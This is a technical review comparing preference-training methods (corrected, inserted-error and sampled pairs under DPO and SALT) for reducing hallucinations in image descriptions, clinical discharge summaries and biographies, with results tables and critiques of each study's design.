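Part of the benefit of SFT may be unrelated to preparing the model for DPO. SFT trains the model on 4,800 ground-truth answers as well as on the revisions, and Yang and colleagues did not test the two sets separately. More data also had little effect on the SFT model but improved the final model considerably, so the model learned something during DPO that it had not learned during SFT.

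The other loss terms mattered too. Without the image term, the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER rose from 11.6% to 15.4%, and 15.7% of its descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence, compared with 0.6% for the full method. Without the anchor, the hallucination rate was 13.2%, and 6.7% of descriptions got stuck.

Removing the sentence weights had a small effect. The 7B model's hallucination rate rose to 12.6% on AMBER and from 13.0% to 17.0% on Object HalBench, and the 13B model's rose by about two points on each benchmark. This test removed the weights for error severity and for image errors together, so it can't isolate the value of locating false sentences.

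The published severity weights contradict their stated purpose, which is to focus training on the errors and their corrections. A sentence with no error gets a weight of 2.5, while a totally wrong one gets 1.0. Either the published list contains a mistake or the method worked despite emphasising the wrong sentences.

### Fewer errors and fewer details

The final 7B model's descriptions covered 47.9% of the objects in AMBER's images, down from 51.6% for the original model. SFT had slightly increased this coverage, so the loss came from the DPO stage. Yang and colleagues describe the trained model as somewhat conservative. In one of their examples, an image of a young man looking at his phone, the original model's description included the phone but the OPA-DPO model's did not.

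The model also became more cautious about yes-or-no questions. On POPE's hardest set, the share of its "yes" answers that were right rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it said "yes" less often. Its general helpfulness score on LLaVA-Bench barely changed, at 83.2 compared with 83.0.

Some of this caution is useful. Yang and colleagues asked models questions with a false premise, such as what a girl is wearing in a picture that shows only a basketball. The original model answered as if the girl were there, and the model trained with DPO but not SFT generally made the same kind of mistake. In their examples, the model trained with both recognised the false premise.

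### Corrections compared with sampled pairs

RLAIF-V is the main rival to these correction methods. It trains on sampled pairs verified by another model. Yang and colleagues argue that its success supports their theory, because both responses in each pair are on-policy. They retested the publicly released models and copied the RLHF-V and HSA-DPO results from the HSA-DPO paper.

| Method | Training examples | AMBER | Objects mentioned | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench |
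|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B** | 0 | 34.7% | 51.6% | 61% | 55.7% |
| HA-DPO | 6,000 | 35.6% | 52.1% | 65% | 54.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4% | 38% | 16.0% |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 11.6% | 47.9% | 45% | 13.0% |
| **LLaVA-1.5-13B** | 0 | 31.8% | 51.9% | 52% | 51.0% |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 | 25.1% | 46.1% | 49% | – |
| HSA-DPO | 8,000 | 13.4% | 47.3% | 48% | – |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 12.8% | 48.3% | 39% | 16.3% |

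OPA-DPO did better than RLAIF-V on both tests of image description, with less than a third as many training examples. But RLAIF-V scored higher on MMHal-Bench's questions (an average of 3.00 out of 6, against 2.83), mentioned more objects, and made slightly fewer mistakes per object on Object HalBench (3.7% against 4.3%).

HSA-DPO came close to OPA-DPO on AMBER without an SFT step. Its drop to 13.4% is also larger than the table suggests, because Xiao and colleagues measured a starting rate of 36.4% for the same model. This counts against the claim that DPO can't learn from corrections. However, HSA-DPO's corrections may have been closer to on-policy, because the model being trained also did the rewriting.

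The data sizes are not a fair measure of efficiency either, because OPA-DPO's ground-truth answers are 4,800 of the preferred responses that RLAIF-V's judge had already selected. OPA-DPO then adds a revision by GPT-4V, a stronger model than that judge.

OPA-DPO also benefits from its image term and anchor, which are unrelated to the corrections. When Yang and colleagues removed both, the 7B model had a hallucination rate of 16.2% on AMBER and mentioned 50.4% of the objects, the same as RLAIF-V. It still had fewer responses with a false object than RLAIF-V on Object HalBench (13.0%), but it got stuck repeating itself on 15.1% of AMBER's images. A fair comparison of the pairs would use the same prompts, number of examples and loss for both methods.

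### Retests by other groups

Liu and colleagues tested the released 7B models on a wider range of benchmarks. They used GPT-4o as the judge for MMHal-Bench because they considered the original text-only judge unreliable.

| Measure | Original model | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a false object (Object HalBench) | 51.4% | 9.4% | 6.4% |
| Objects mentioned (AMBER) | 50.0% | 49.8% | 45.2% |
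| MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | 1.90 | 2.54 | 2.78 |
| Total change in accuracy on four general tests (points) | – | −6.7 | −11.8 |

OPA-DPO again hallucinated least, and with this judge it also beat RLAIF-V on MMHal-Bench, but it left out more objects. When Liu and colleagues combined accuracy and coverage of objects on AMBER into a single score, OPA-DPO got 61.8, below the original model's 65.0 and RLAIF-V's 65.8, because it lost more in coverage than it gained in accuracy.

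OPA-DPO did better in a later retest reported in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026). Its hallucination rate on AMBER was 13.7%, compared with 15.8% for RLAIF-V, and the two tied at 8.6% on Object HalBench. On CV-Bench, a test of basic visual understanding, OPA-DPO fell from the original model's 61.9% to 59.5%, while RLAIF-V fell to 42.4%. The evidence therefore conflicts on which model lost more general ability.

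### Later tests of on-policy data

Yu, Xu and colleagues tested whether the chosen response needs to be on-policy. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the model and paired one without hallucinations with one that contained them. For comparison, they replaced only the chosen response with a ground-truth answer from the dataset. After DPO with its own responses as the chosen ones, the model mentioned a false object in 13.7% of its responses on Object HalBench, compared with 24.3% when the ground-truth answers were used. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rates were 34% and 48%, respectively.

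This supports a preference for on-policy text, but it also shows that off-policy text can still help. Training on the ground-truth answers halved the model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which was 48.7% before this round. Those answers are separate texts that can differ from the model's own in length, style and detail. A corrected response keeps most of the model's wording, so it should be at less of a disadvantage.

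Nam and Jeong's experiment shows a larger effect. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B write eight descriptions of each image using a list of visible objects, and a judge picked the best and worst for DPO. The trained model's hallucination rate on AMBER was 9.6%. When stronger models wrote the descriptions instead, the rate was 18.5% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 24.3% with GPT-5 mini and 25.6% with Qwen3-VL-30B. But switching models changed both responses in each pair, so the rejected ones no longer contained LLaVA's own errors, and the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the chosen ones.

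Two studies of DPO on general preferences suggest that the value of on-policy data depends on the task and the stage of training. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy data helped mainly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as maths, and made little difference in open-ended writing. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained models in two rounds with every combination of on-policy and off-policy data. It concluded that off-policy pairs work better early in preference training and on-policy pairs later.

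Differences in style may explain some of the trouble with off-policy responses. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained a language model on new documents, then used DPO with reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference answers mainly in style. Plain DPO did not improve accuracy. Accuracy improved when they reversed the preference in the pairs whose rejected answer was correct, and weighted those pairs to cancel the overall difference in style. Both methods used the same reference answers, so the low probability of those answers does not explain why plain DPO failed.

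Changing the loss can also reduce hallucination without an SFT step. After plain DPO on RLHF-V's corrections, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 22.9% on AMBER, close to the 22.6% Yang and colleagues got from DPO without SFT. The rate fell to 17.1% when Zhang and colleagues applied their token weights only to the chosen responses.

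## SYNFAC-EDIT: correcting errors versus inserting them in clinical summaries

The OPA-DPO tests compared corrections with sampled pairs. Direct comparisons between corrections and inserted errors are rarer. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made both types of pair from the same collection of clinical notes. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 either corrected a model-written summary or inserted errors into a reference summary from the patient's record.

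In SYNFAC-EDIT, inserting errors gave better results than correcting them, and training on corrections made the larger of the two models worse. But the pairs differed in much more than the direction of the edit, so the experiment is weak evidence against correction in general.

### The add and omit instructions

Mishra and colleagues trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) to turn a hospital's account of a patient's stay into discharge instructions. They used 5,000 notes for training and 128 for testing, all from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a hospital in Massachusetts. The work extended their 2023 study, *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, in which they had only inserted errors.

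The editing model first lists its edits and then applies them. Each edit either adds or omits a phrase, so changing "high fever" to "mild fever" takes one addition and one omission. When correcting, the editor adds phrases that are needed for accurate diagnosis and treatment and omits phrases that aren't. When inserting errors, it does the reverse. In both cases, the prompt specifies equal numbers of additions and omissions and allows at most five extra words overall.

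The correction prompt calls for a summary that agrees with the note, but the definitions of the two operations mention importance, not truth. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote instructions for a patient recovering from heart surgery. GPT-4 added that the patient had had a triple bypass and a valve replacement, and omitted a warning not to put creams or ointments on the incisions. Neither edit corrected a false statement. A doctor rated the addition useful and the omission not useful.

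Some inserted "errors" are also omissions. In another example, GPT-4 removed shortness of breath and palpitations from a list of symptoms for which the patient should see a doctor. The shortened list is more dangerous, but everything on it is still true. Many of these pairs therefore train a model on what to include as much as on what is correct.

The edits were also larger than the five-word limit suggests. On ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4's corrections scored 0.73 against the original summaries, and its insertions scored 0.86. GPT-3.5 rewrote much more, scoring 0.55 for both corrections and insertions.

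### How SALT works

Mishra and colleagues trained with both DPO and SALT (sequence alignment (un)likelihood training), a loss designed for small edits. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj developed SALT for notes that clinicians had corrected, in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023).

SALT first aligns the two texts with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to match up DNA or protein sequences. In Yao and colleagues' example, a clinician changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The alignment finds that the texts share "patient" and "aspirin". The words "takes", "one" and "daily" appear only in the original, and "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" only in the correction. The loss then treats these groups separately:

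$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -\Big[\alpha_1 \sum_{\text{shared}} \log p_i + \alpha_2 \sum_{\text{added}} \log p_i + \alpha_3 \sum_{\text{removed}} \log (1 - p_i)\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $i$ after the note and the preceding text, and the $\alpha$ weights set the strength of each term. Added tokens appear only in the chosen text and removed tokens only in the rejected one. The first two terms are ordinary likelihood training. The third, called an unlikelihood term, makes the removed tokens less likely. (The formula printed in *SYNFAC-EDIT* has the opposite sign on this term, which would make them more likely, but the accompanying text describes the version above.)

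Yao and colleagues argue that DPO is poorly suited to edits because it penalises the whole rejected summary, although most of its words also appear in the chosen one. This objection applies only to shared words after the first edit, since those before it cancel out in the loss. SALT never penalises shared words, but like any likelihood term, it also reinforces errors that the corrector missed.

SALT also affects answers that appear in neither text, in a way that depends on how likely the error is. Take the date of Mary Wollstonecraft's book again, with the wrong "1796" at a probability of 0.60 and a third date, "1790", at 0.20. As before, the likelihood term for the correct date pushes the logit of "1790" down by 0.20. The unlikelihood term for "1796" pushes it up by

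$$\frac{p_b\, p_k}{1 - p_b} = \frac{0.60 \times 0.20}{0.40} = 0.30,$$

where $p_b$ is the probability of the error and $p_k$ that of the third answer. With equal weights, the net push is 0.10 upward, so at first SALT makes this competitor's logit rise slightly. Once "1796" has fallen below 0.50, the net push turns downward and SALT starts to suppress the other wrong dates as well.

### SALT and DPO on clinicians' own edits

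Yao and colleagues tested both losses on real corrections. Doctors and scribes had edited machine-written notes of doctor–patient conversations as part of their normal work, for example by changing "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain". Their edits changed only about 6% of the tokens. The training set had 1,279 edited passages, and the comparison with DPO used a GPT-2 model with only 117 million parameters.

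SALT scored 39.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 against the clinicians' versions, compared with 37.9 for DPO and 38.1 for likelihood training on the edited notes alone. Yao and colleagues also measured how often training raised the edited note's probability by more than the original's on unseen pairs, which is closer to DPO's own objective. The difference was clearer on this measure. DPO succeeded in 48% of cases, no better than chance, and SALT in 59%. A higher $\beta$ raised DPO's figure to 53% but lowered its ROUGE scores.

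Likelihood training alone reached only 37%. Making the corrected note more likely usually made the uncorrected one even more likely, which is a good reason to keep a rejected response in the training data.

### GPT-2's results

The table shows *SYNFAC-EDIT*'s results for GPT-2 with GPT-4's edits. The SFT row shows results for a model that Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned on the reference summaries. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference's wording a summary reproduces in the same order, and UMLS-F1 measures how well its medical terms match the reference's. G-Eval is GPT-4's rating of factual consistency from 1 to 10. For the last column, two medical students reviewed 50 summaries and chose between each trained model and the SFT model, without ties.

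| Training | ROUGE-L | UMLS-F1 | G-Eval | Preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.51 | 31.83 | 3.96 | – |
| Corrections, DPO | 34.30 | 33.64 | 4.34 | 72% |
| Corrections, SALT | 36.95 | 34.35 | 4.48 | 74% |
| Inserted errors, DPO | 37.35 | 34.76 | 4.42 | 78% |
| Inserted errors, SALT | 38.55 | 36.47 | 4.60 | 72% |

Both types of pair helped, according to GPT-4 and the students. SALT beat DPO on all three automatic measures, both for corrections and for inserted errors. The students' choices don't confirm this, because SALT was two points ahead on corrections but six points behind on inserted errors, and 50 summaries are too few to establish differences that small.

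SALT did worse with GPT-3.5's edits. With inserted errors, the students preferred the SALT model to SFT only 44% of the time, compared with 62% for the DPO model. With corrections, they preferred SALT 53% of the time and DPO 66%. Mishra and colleagues think this is because GPT-3.5 often rewrote whole sentences, which made the alignment noisy, so SALT penalised and rewarded the wrong words. This is plausible, although GPT-4's edits may also have been better in other ways.

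With the same loss, models trained on inserted errors scored higher than models trained on corrections on every automatic measure. The gap is large on ROUGE-L (3.05 points for DPO) but only 0.08 and 0.12 points on G-Eval. The students compared each model with SFT but never compared the two kinds of model with each other.

### Llama 2 and another model's mistakes

Llama 2's results differed greatly depending on whether the edits corrected errors or inserted them. Mishra and colleagues left the correction results out of the main comparison and reported them in an appendix, without G-Eval scores or human judgements.

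| Training (GPT-4's edits) | ROUGE-L | UMLS-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.03 | 35.47 |
| Corrections, DPO | 34.92 | 32.95 |
| Corrections, SALT | 34.70 | 32.04 |
| Inserted errors, DPO | 40.47 | 36.82 |
| Inserted errors, SALT | 40.50 | 37.51 |

The likely reason is that Llama 2 did not write the rejected summaries. The paper says only that a "small LM" wrote the text that GPT-4 corrected, but its example of such a model is GPT-2, the smaller of the two models it trained, so the rejected summaries were probably close to GPT-2's own output. For Llama 2, these were not corrected pairs in the strict sense, because they penalised mistakes that it might never have made.

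The chosen summaries, which were a weaker model's text with some edits, were also a problem. Training on them lowered Llama 2's ROUGE-L score to about 34.8, almost the same as GPT-2's after SFT. Mishra and colleagues suggest that corrections of such low-quality text were too simple to help a model like Llama 2.

### What the doctor and students thought of the edits

Mishra and colleagues also asked a doctor and two medical students to rate the edits on ten samples. The raters saw each summary before and after editing and chose the version they would prefer as that patient's discharge instructions.

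Inserting errors worked as intended, since raters preferred the damaged summary only 7% of the time. But they preferred GPT-4's corrected summary only 27% of the time, and GPT-3.5's only 33%. With three raters each judging ten samples, the original summary was preferred to GPT-4's correction in 22 of 30 judgements, yet training treated the correction as the better response.

The raters' verdicts on individual edits suggest why. About 52% of GPT-4's additions improved factuality, but only 12% of its omissions did. Overall, about a third of its correction instructions helped. (The published total is 43%, but the paper seems to have swapped that figure with GPT-3.5's total for inserted errors.) Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models find it hard to identify and remove incorrect information. However, the prompt required the models to omit as many non-essential phrases as they added, so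 even a summary with nothing superfluous would lose something, such as the advice about creams.

Ten samples are too few for precise percentages, and the raters' agreement was modest. Their kappa score (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.37 for preferences about GPT-4's corrections and 0.73 for those about its inserted errors, where the better summary was presumably easier to spot.

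It is surprising, then, that GPT-2 improved after training on the corrections. A difference in the questions may explain it. Raters chose between edited summaries based on which one they would rather use, while the students judging the trained models looked for missing or wrong information that could lead to errors in treatment. A model that has learned to mention the patient's operation could do well on the students' test, even if it has also learned to drop some practical advice.

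### Why the comparison favours inserted errors

The evaluation favored inserting errors over correcting them, for a reason unrelated to the errors themselves. When errors were inserted, the chosen text in each pair was the reference summary, and ROUGE-L and UMLS-F1 both measure similarity to reference summaries. GPT-4 was also given the reference for its G-Eval ratings. When errors were corrected, the model was trained toward edited machine text but was still evaluated against the references.

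References are not always faithful to the note, either. One reference in the paper mentions a letter excusing the patient from work, but the account of the hospital stay does not mention one. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, found that this affects training. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on clinicians' discharge instructions from a newer version of the database, the number of hallucinations in its summaries rose from 29 to 57. A score based on similarity to references could easily miss this increase.

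The experiment shows that a good reference with inserted errors is better training data than a poor summary with mediocre corrections. To test whether the direction of the edit matters, someone could have Llama 2 write a summary, correct it, and then insert a different error into the corrected version. The corrected version would be the chosen response in both pairs, and the pairs would differ only in whether the rejected error was Llama 2's own.

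### Corrections of the model's own summaries

Seethakantha and colleagues' method uses the model's own errors. Llama-3.1-8B writes discharge instructions, and a detector flags statements that the note doesn't support. The model revises those parts, and the process repeats until it reaches a limit or the detector finds nothing more. For DPO, the revised summary is the chosen response and the first draft is the rejected one. The policy writes both, so the corrections should be much closer to on-policy than GPT-4's.

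Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each summary counted the errors.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported statements | Contradictions of the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| SFT on clinicians' text | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision when answering, no detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision when answering, with the detector | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| DPO on the revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

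The detector in the last two rows was MedCAT, which links medical terms in a text to standard vocabularies. DPO halved the number of errors, and the clinicians' average rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90, so the model does not seem to have reduced errors by leaving out important information. The DPO-trained model also did better than the revision process that produced its training data.

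The improvement came entirely from fewer unsupported statements. Revising an answer removed nearly all of its contradictions, but the model trained on revisions made as many contradictions as before. One possible explanation is that leaving out procedures that aren't in the note is a general habit, which a model can learn from examples about other patients, while getting a particular detail right depends on reading that patient's note correctly. The counts are small, and the gains varied by model. By a single clinician's count, errors fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B. Seethakantha and colleagues did not compare their pairs with pairs made by inserting errors or ranking samples.

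### Ranking samples instead of correcting them

Other recent work on summaries ranks samples, which requires no corrector. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write eight summaries for each set of hospital notes. A verifier checked the claims in each summary, and the researchers paired a well-supported summary with a poorly supported one only if the two made similar numbers of claims, so that a summary would not be preferred just for saying less.

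After DPO on 1,513 such pairs, the share of claims that GPT-4o judged unsupported fell from 11.6% to 6.4%. Two researchers in the field, who did not know which model wrote each summary, preferred the trained model's summaries for faithfulness in 56 of 100 comparisons and the original model's in 18.

The verifier was poor at judging single claims. Only about 29% of the contradictions it flagged most confidently were real, so a corrector that acted on those flags would mostly have rewritten claims it should have left alone. But the rejected summaries averaged 4.8 suspect claims and the chosen ones 0.5, and a gap that wide can remain even if many individual flags are wrong.

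In general summarisation, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, use sampling alone to get pairs that usually differ in only a few words, which gives them some of the localization of a corrected pair. They use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts as it writes, and pair the top-ranked summary with the second. The model assigns both a high probability. Two automatic metrics then compare each summary with the source document, one measuring similarity of meaning and the other checking whether the source implies the summary. They drop a pair if the metrics disagree, which happened for 27% to 37% of pairs.

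They tested the method on one-sentence summaries of news articles, scored by a separate consistency metric, AlignScore. BART, an older model with 406 million parameters, improved from 61.9 to 86.6. Llama-3.2-3B started at 86.1 and reached 88.7. They also trained BART on less similar pairs:

| Second summary in the pair | Similarity of the pair | AlignScore, two metrics agree | AlignScore, best beam summary always chosen |
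|---|---|---|---|
| Second best from beam search | 94.0 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| Most probable word at each step | 82.6 | 86.1 | 36.3 |
| Random sampling | 34.9 | 72.0 | 66.4 |

With reliable labels, the similar pairs worked much better than the dissimilar ones, and Ye and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting. This is encouraging for training on near-identical responses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the dissimilar pairs were also less realistic. BART's randomly sampled summaries scored only 19.2 to begin with, so they contained many errors that BART would not make with beam search.

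The last column comes from an earlier method that always prefers the top summary from beam search without checking it. On the middle row's pairs, training with that rule lowered BART's accuracy from 61.9 to 36.3, while training with labels from the two metrics raised it to 86.1. This fits the earlier warning about wrong labels in near-identical pairs.

Although consistency improved, GPT-4o-mini preferred the summaries of the SFT or untuned models in seven of eight comparisons of overall quality, which included how informative the summaries were. Ye and colleagues found that their models had dropped details that might have been wrong.

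## EVER and FenCE: correcting, deleting or selecting claims in biographies

A model writing a summary has the source document to draw on, but a model writing a biography from memory has only what it learned in earlier training. A corrector with a search engine can therefore add facts the model doesn't know to the chosen response. EVER (2023) corrects false claims in biographies, and FenCE (2024) either corrects or deletes them. The FenCE experiments also compare corrected pairs with pairs made by sampling responses and verifying them, using the same model and fact-checker. The sampled pairs did slightly better than the corrected ones, and combining the two did best.

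### Correcting a biography as the model writes it

In EVER, a method from Kang and colleagues, the model checks each sentence before writing the next one, whereas most correctors edit a finished response. The model lists the details that could be false, such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It answers these questions from memory or with evidence from Google Search. If a detail fails, the model revises the sentence and checks it again, adding a "not sure" warning if it still can't verify the result. It then continues from the corrected text.

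The order matters because one error can lead to others. If the model writes that Mary Wollstonecraft was a painter, its next sentences may describe her exhibitions. An editor of the finished text would have to find and fix all of these errors, but EVER replaces "painter" before the model mentions any exhibition.

Kang and colleagues compared EVER with RARR, Gao and colleagues' system for editing finished text, on biographies of 183 people. They measured FActScore, the share of a response's claims that an automatic checker finds supported. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 36.8% on its own, 37.8% with RARR, and 76.9% with EVER and a search engine. Correcting text during generation rather than afterwards may not explain the whole gap, because the two systems also find and rewrite false claims differently.

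Early correction has a drawback for preference pairs because the model writes new text after each correction. The chosen response may therefore share little more than its opening with the biography the model would otherwise have written. EVER's pairs also depart from the strict definition of a corrected pair because the rejected responses are 20 separate biographies of the same person sampled from the model, not the draft that EVER corrected. These biographies contain the model's own errors, but the pairs don't show where those errors are.

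Kang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat with DPO on several versions of the data.

| Chosen responses | FActScore |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.8% |
| The model's own samples, ranked by FActScore | 45.4% |
| EVER, checking from memory | 47.3% |
| Biographies written with search results, no correction | 50.2% |
| EVER, checking with search results | 52.8% |
| EVER, writing and checking with search results | 53.9% |

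These results probably overstate how well the training generalises. According to Xie and colleagues, who developed FenCE, EVER used the same people for training and testing, so the model could have memorised facts about them. This would help most where the chosen biographies contained facts from a search engine. The problem affects the comparison between EVER's memory-only version and the ranked samples less, but the difference there is only 1.9 points.

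### How FenCE builds its pairs

FenCE is a model that checks single claims against documents. Xie and colleagues made it by training Llama-3-8B-chat on people's judgements of factuality and written explanations of those judgements. On a benchmark of ten fact-checking datasets, it averaged 74.7% accuracy, with true and false claims counting equally. Llama-3-8B-chat scored 66.4% without this training, and GPT-4 scored 75.3%.

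The method for improving another model's biographies has six steps:

1. The model writes five biographies of a person.
2. Llama-3-70B-chat splits a passage into claims. FenCE compares each claim with documents from a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, labels it supported, contradictory or unverified, and explains the label.
3. For each claim that FenCE doesn't find supported, the researchers ask the model "Is this claim factual?" The model deletes the claim if it answers "unknown" and otherwise corrects it, using FenCE's explanation.
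4. The model writes the next passage from the revised text, as in EVER. It revises at most three false claims in each of the first three passages.
5. FenCE scores all ten versions, five original and five revised, by the share of their claims that are true.
6. SFT trains the model on the highest-scoring versions. DPO then trains it to prefer each of these to every version with a lower score.

Most of the resulting pairs compare versions of different drafts, much as sampled-and-verified pairs do, rather than a revision with its own original. If the researchers keep the top three versions, each person yields up to 24 pairs, and at most three of these contain two versions of the same draft.

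The scoring in step 5 partly protects against bad corrections. If a revision makes a biography worse, FenCE can score it below the original, so the revision won't be the preferred response in DPO training. But FenCE also guides the revisions, so the scoring won't catch errors that it makes consistently.

### Corrected pairs against sampled pairs

Xie and colleagues tested the parts of this method on Llama-3-8B-chat, always using FenCE as the evaluator. They trained on biographies of 400 people and tested on those of 100 others. The counts are averages per biography.

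| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.83 | 17.16 | 50.96% |
| SFT on the best sample | 21.19 | 16.47 | 56.26% |
| Corrected pairs | 20.68 | 14.42 | 58.91% |
| Sampled-and-verified pairs | 20.07 | 12.89 | 60.89% |
| Both combined | 20.03 | 11.09 | 64.37% |
| Both combined, unknown facts deleted | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.41% |

Every version made more true claims and fewer false ones than the original model, so the improvement did not come simply from making fewer claims.

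Sampled-and-verified pairs beat corrected pairs by two points. When the original chat model did the evaluation instead of FenCE, their lead was 1.3 points for Llama 3 and 3.9 for Llama 2. Kang and colleagues found the reverse, but this result is more trustworthy because the test used a separate set of people.

It is still not decisive. The 100 test biographies contain about 3,300 claims. If the claims were independent, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 1.2 points. Claims about the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

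The two runs also differed in more than the type of pair. The corrected run had five pairs per person, each with the same corrected biography as the preferred response and one of the five samples as the rejected one. The sampled run had up to ten pairs per person and started with SFT on all the samples. As in EVER, at most one of the five corrected pairs contained the draft that the model had corrected. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about minimal corrections, which would keep everything except the false claims.

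Combining the methods gained another 3.5 points over sampling alone. This gain is harder to attribute to chance, but it may come from having more responses to choose from rather than from correction. The combined method chose the best responses from ten versions of each biography, while the sampled run had only five. A control with ten samples and no corrections would show how much of the gain came from the extra versions.

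### Can a true correction teach a model to guess?

If the model has never learned when *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* came out, training it to write "1792" might teach it that date, but it might also teach it to supply a plausible date whenever a sentence needs one. Xie and colleagues introduced deletion because of this worry, citing three studies from 2024.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used SFT to train Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions. Before training, they asked it each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of a fixed size.

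The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the highest accuracy on separate questions, after five to ten passes, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had learned every answer in the training set, including the unknown facts was clearly harmful. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on facts it knew well at the start of training fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between those two points.

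Facts that the model partly knew were the most useful for training. When the model always chose the most probable token, it got these facts right only some of the time. Training on them gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always got right. This is encouraging for correction, since a model that gives the wrong date in one biography may give the right one in another. But a date with a probability of only 2%, like 1792 in the earlier example, would probably count as weakly known at best. Training on weakly known facts for too long also did harm, though less than training on unknown ones.

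Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on true facts can harm a model's accuracy even if the model has seen those facts before. They made two training sets with the same kinds of question and the same answers. One had questions about well-known subjects, such as which country Chrysler is in, and the other had questions about obscure ones. On test questions with different answers, the model trained on well-known subjects got 44.5% right, and the one trained on obscure subjects got 37.4%.

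The second model paid less attention to the name in the question. Ghosal and colleagues argue that it had learned to answer from the type of question alone, for example by outputting "actor" when asked about someone's occupation. Familiar facts can offset this. In further tests, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the most popular half.

The harm also depends on what response the training data attach to an unfamiliar question. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind EVER, showed this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. In one multiple-choice training set, the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, and the trained model tended to guess B or C on new questions it couldn't answer. When the training data instead answered unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model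 gave that answer to other unfamiliar questions. Spreading the same number of "I don't know" answers over questions at random did not have this effect.

Gekhman and colleagues found that "I don't know" answers also prevent the harm from long training. When they substituted these for the answers to unknown questions, the model attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 passes, it attempted slightly fewer questions but was just as accurate.

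In a biography, leaving out a detail is the equivalent of saying "I don't know". Kang, Wallace and colleagues point out that such training texts can take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to remove the details that are unfamiliar to the model. FenCE does this with little effort by questioning the model.

### From SFT to DPO

Most of this evidence comes from SFT. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings may apply to DPO but leave the question to future work. Unlike SFT, DPO also penalises the error.

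A simple model shows why this could matter. Ghosal and colleagues analyse a one-layer network that answers a question by dividing its attention between the subject's name and the type of question. Let $v_s(k)$ be how strongly the name points to answer $k$, and $v_q(k)$ how strongly the question type does. They analysed only SFT, but the same calculation for a DPO pair with correct answer $a$ and error $b$ shows that training increases attention to the name if

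$$v_s(a) - v_s(b) > v_q(a) - v_q(b)$$

In other words, the name must favour the correct answer over the error more than the question type does. If the error was a generic guess such as "actor", the question type favours the error, so the condition is easy to meet. Penalising the guess trains the model to rely more on its stored information about the person. But if the model specifically associates Wollstonecraft's name with 1796, the left side is negative and the condition may fail. Training would then reduce attention to the name in other questions of the same type too. In this model, DPO on a corrected pair can either reduce guessing or increase it, depending on where the error came from.

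The pilot study in *FLAME* is the most direct test in a real language model. It used preference pairs that ranked biographies a model wrote with retrieved documents above those the same model wrote without them.

| Llama-2-7B | True claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| With retrieved documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| SFT on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
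| SFT on retrieval-based biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO on its own ranked biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO, retrieval-based preferred to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

With SFT, using retrieved facts instead of the model's own text lowered the score by 2.2 points. The harm was much greater with DPO, which added about 11 false claims per biography. The retrieval-based biographies contained slightly fewer claims than the model's own, so the model did not simply learn from the pairs to make more claims. This looks like the guessing habit, although other differences between the two texts may have contributed.

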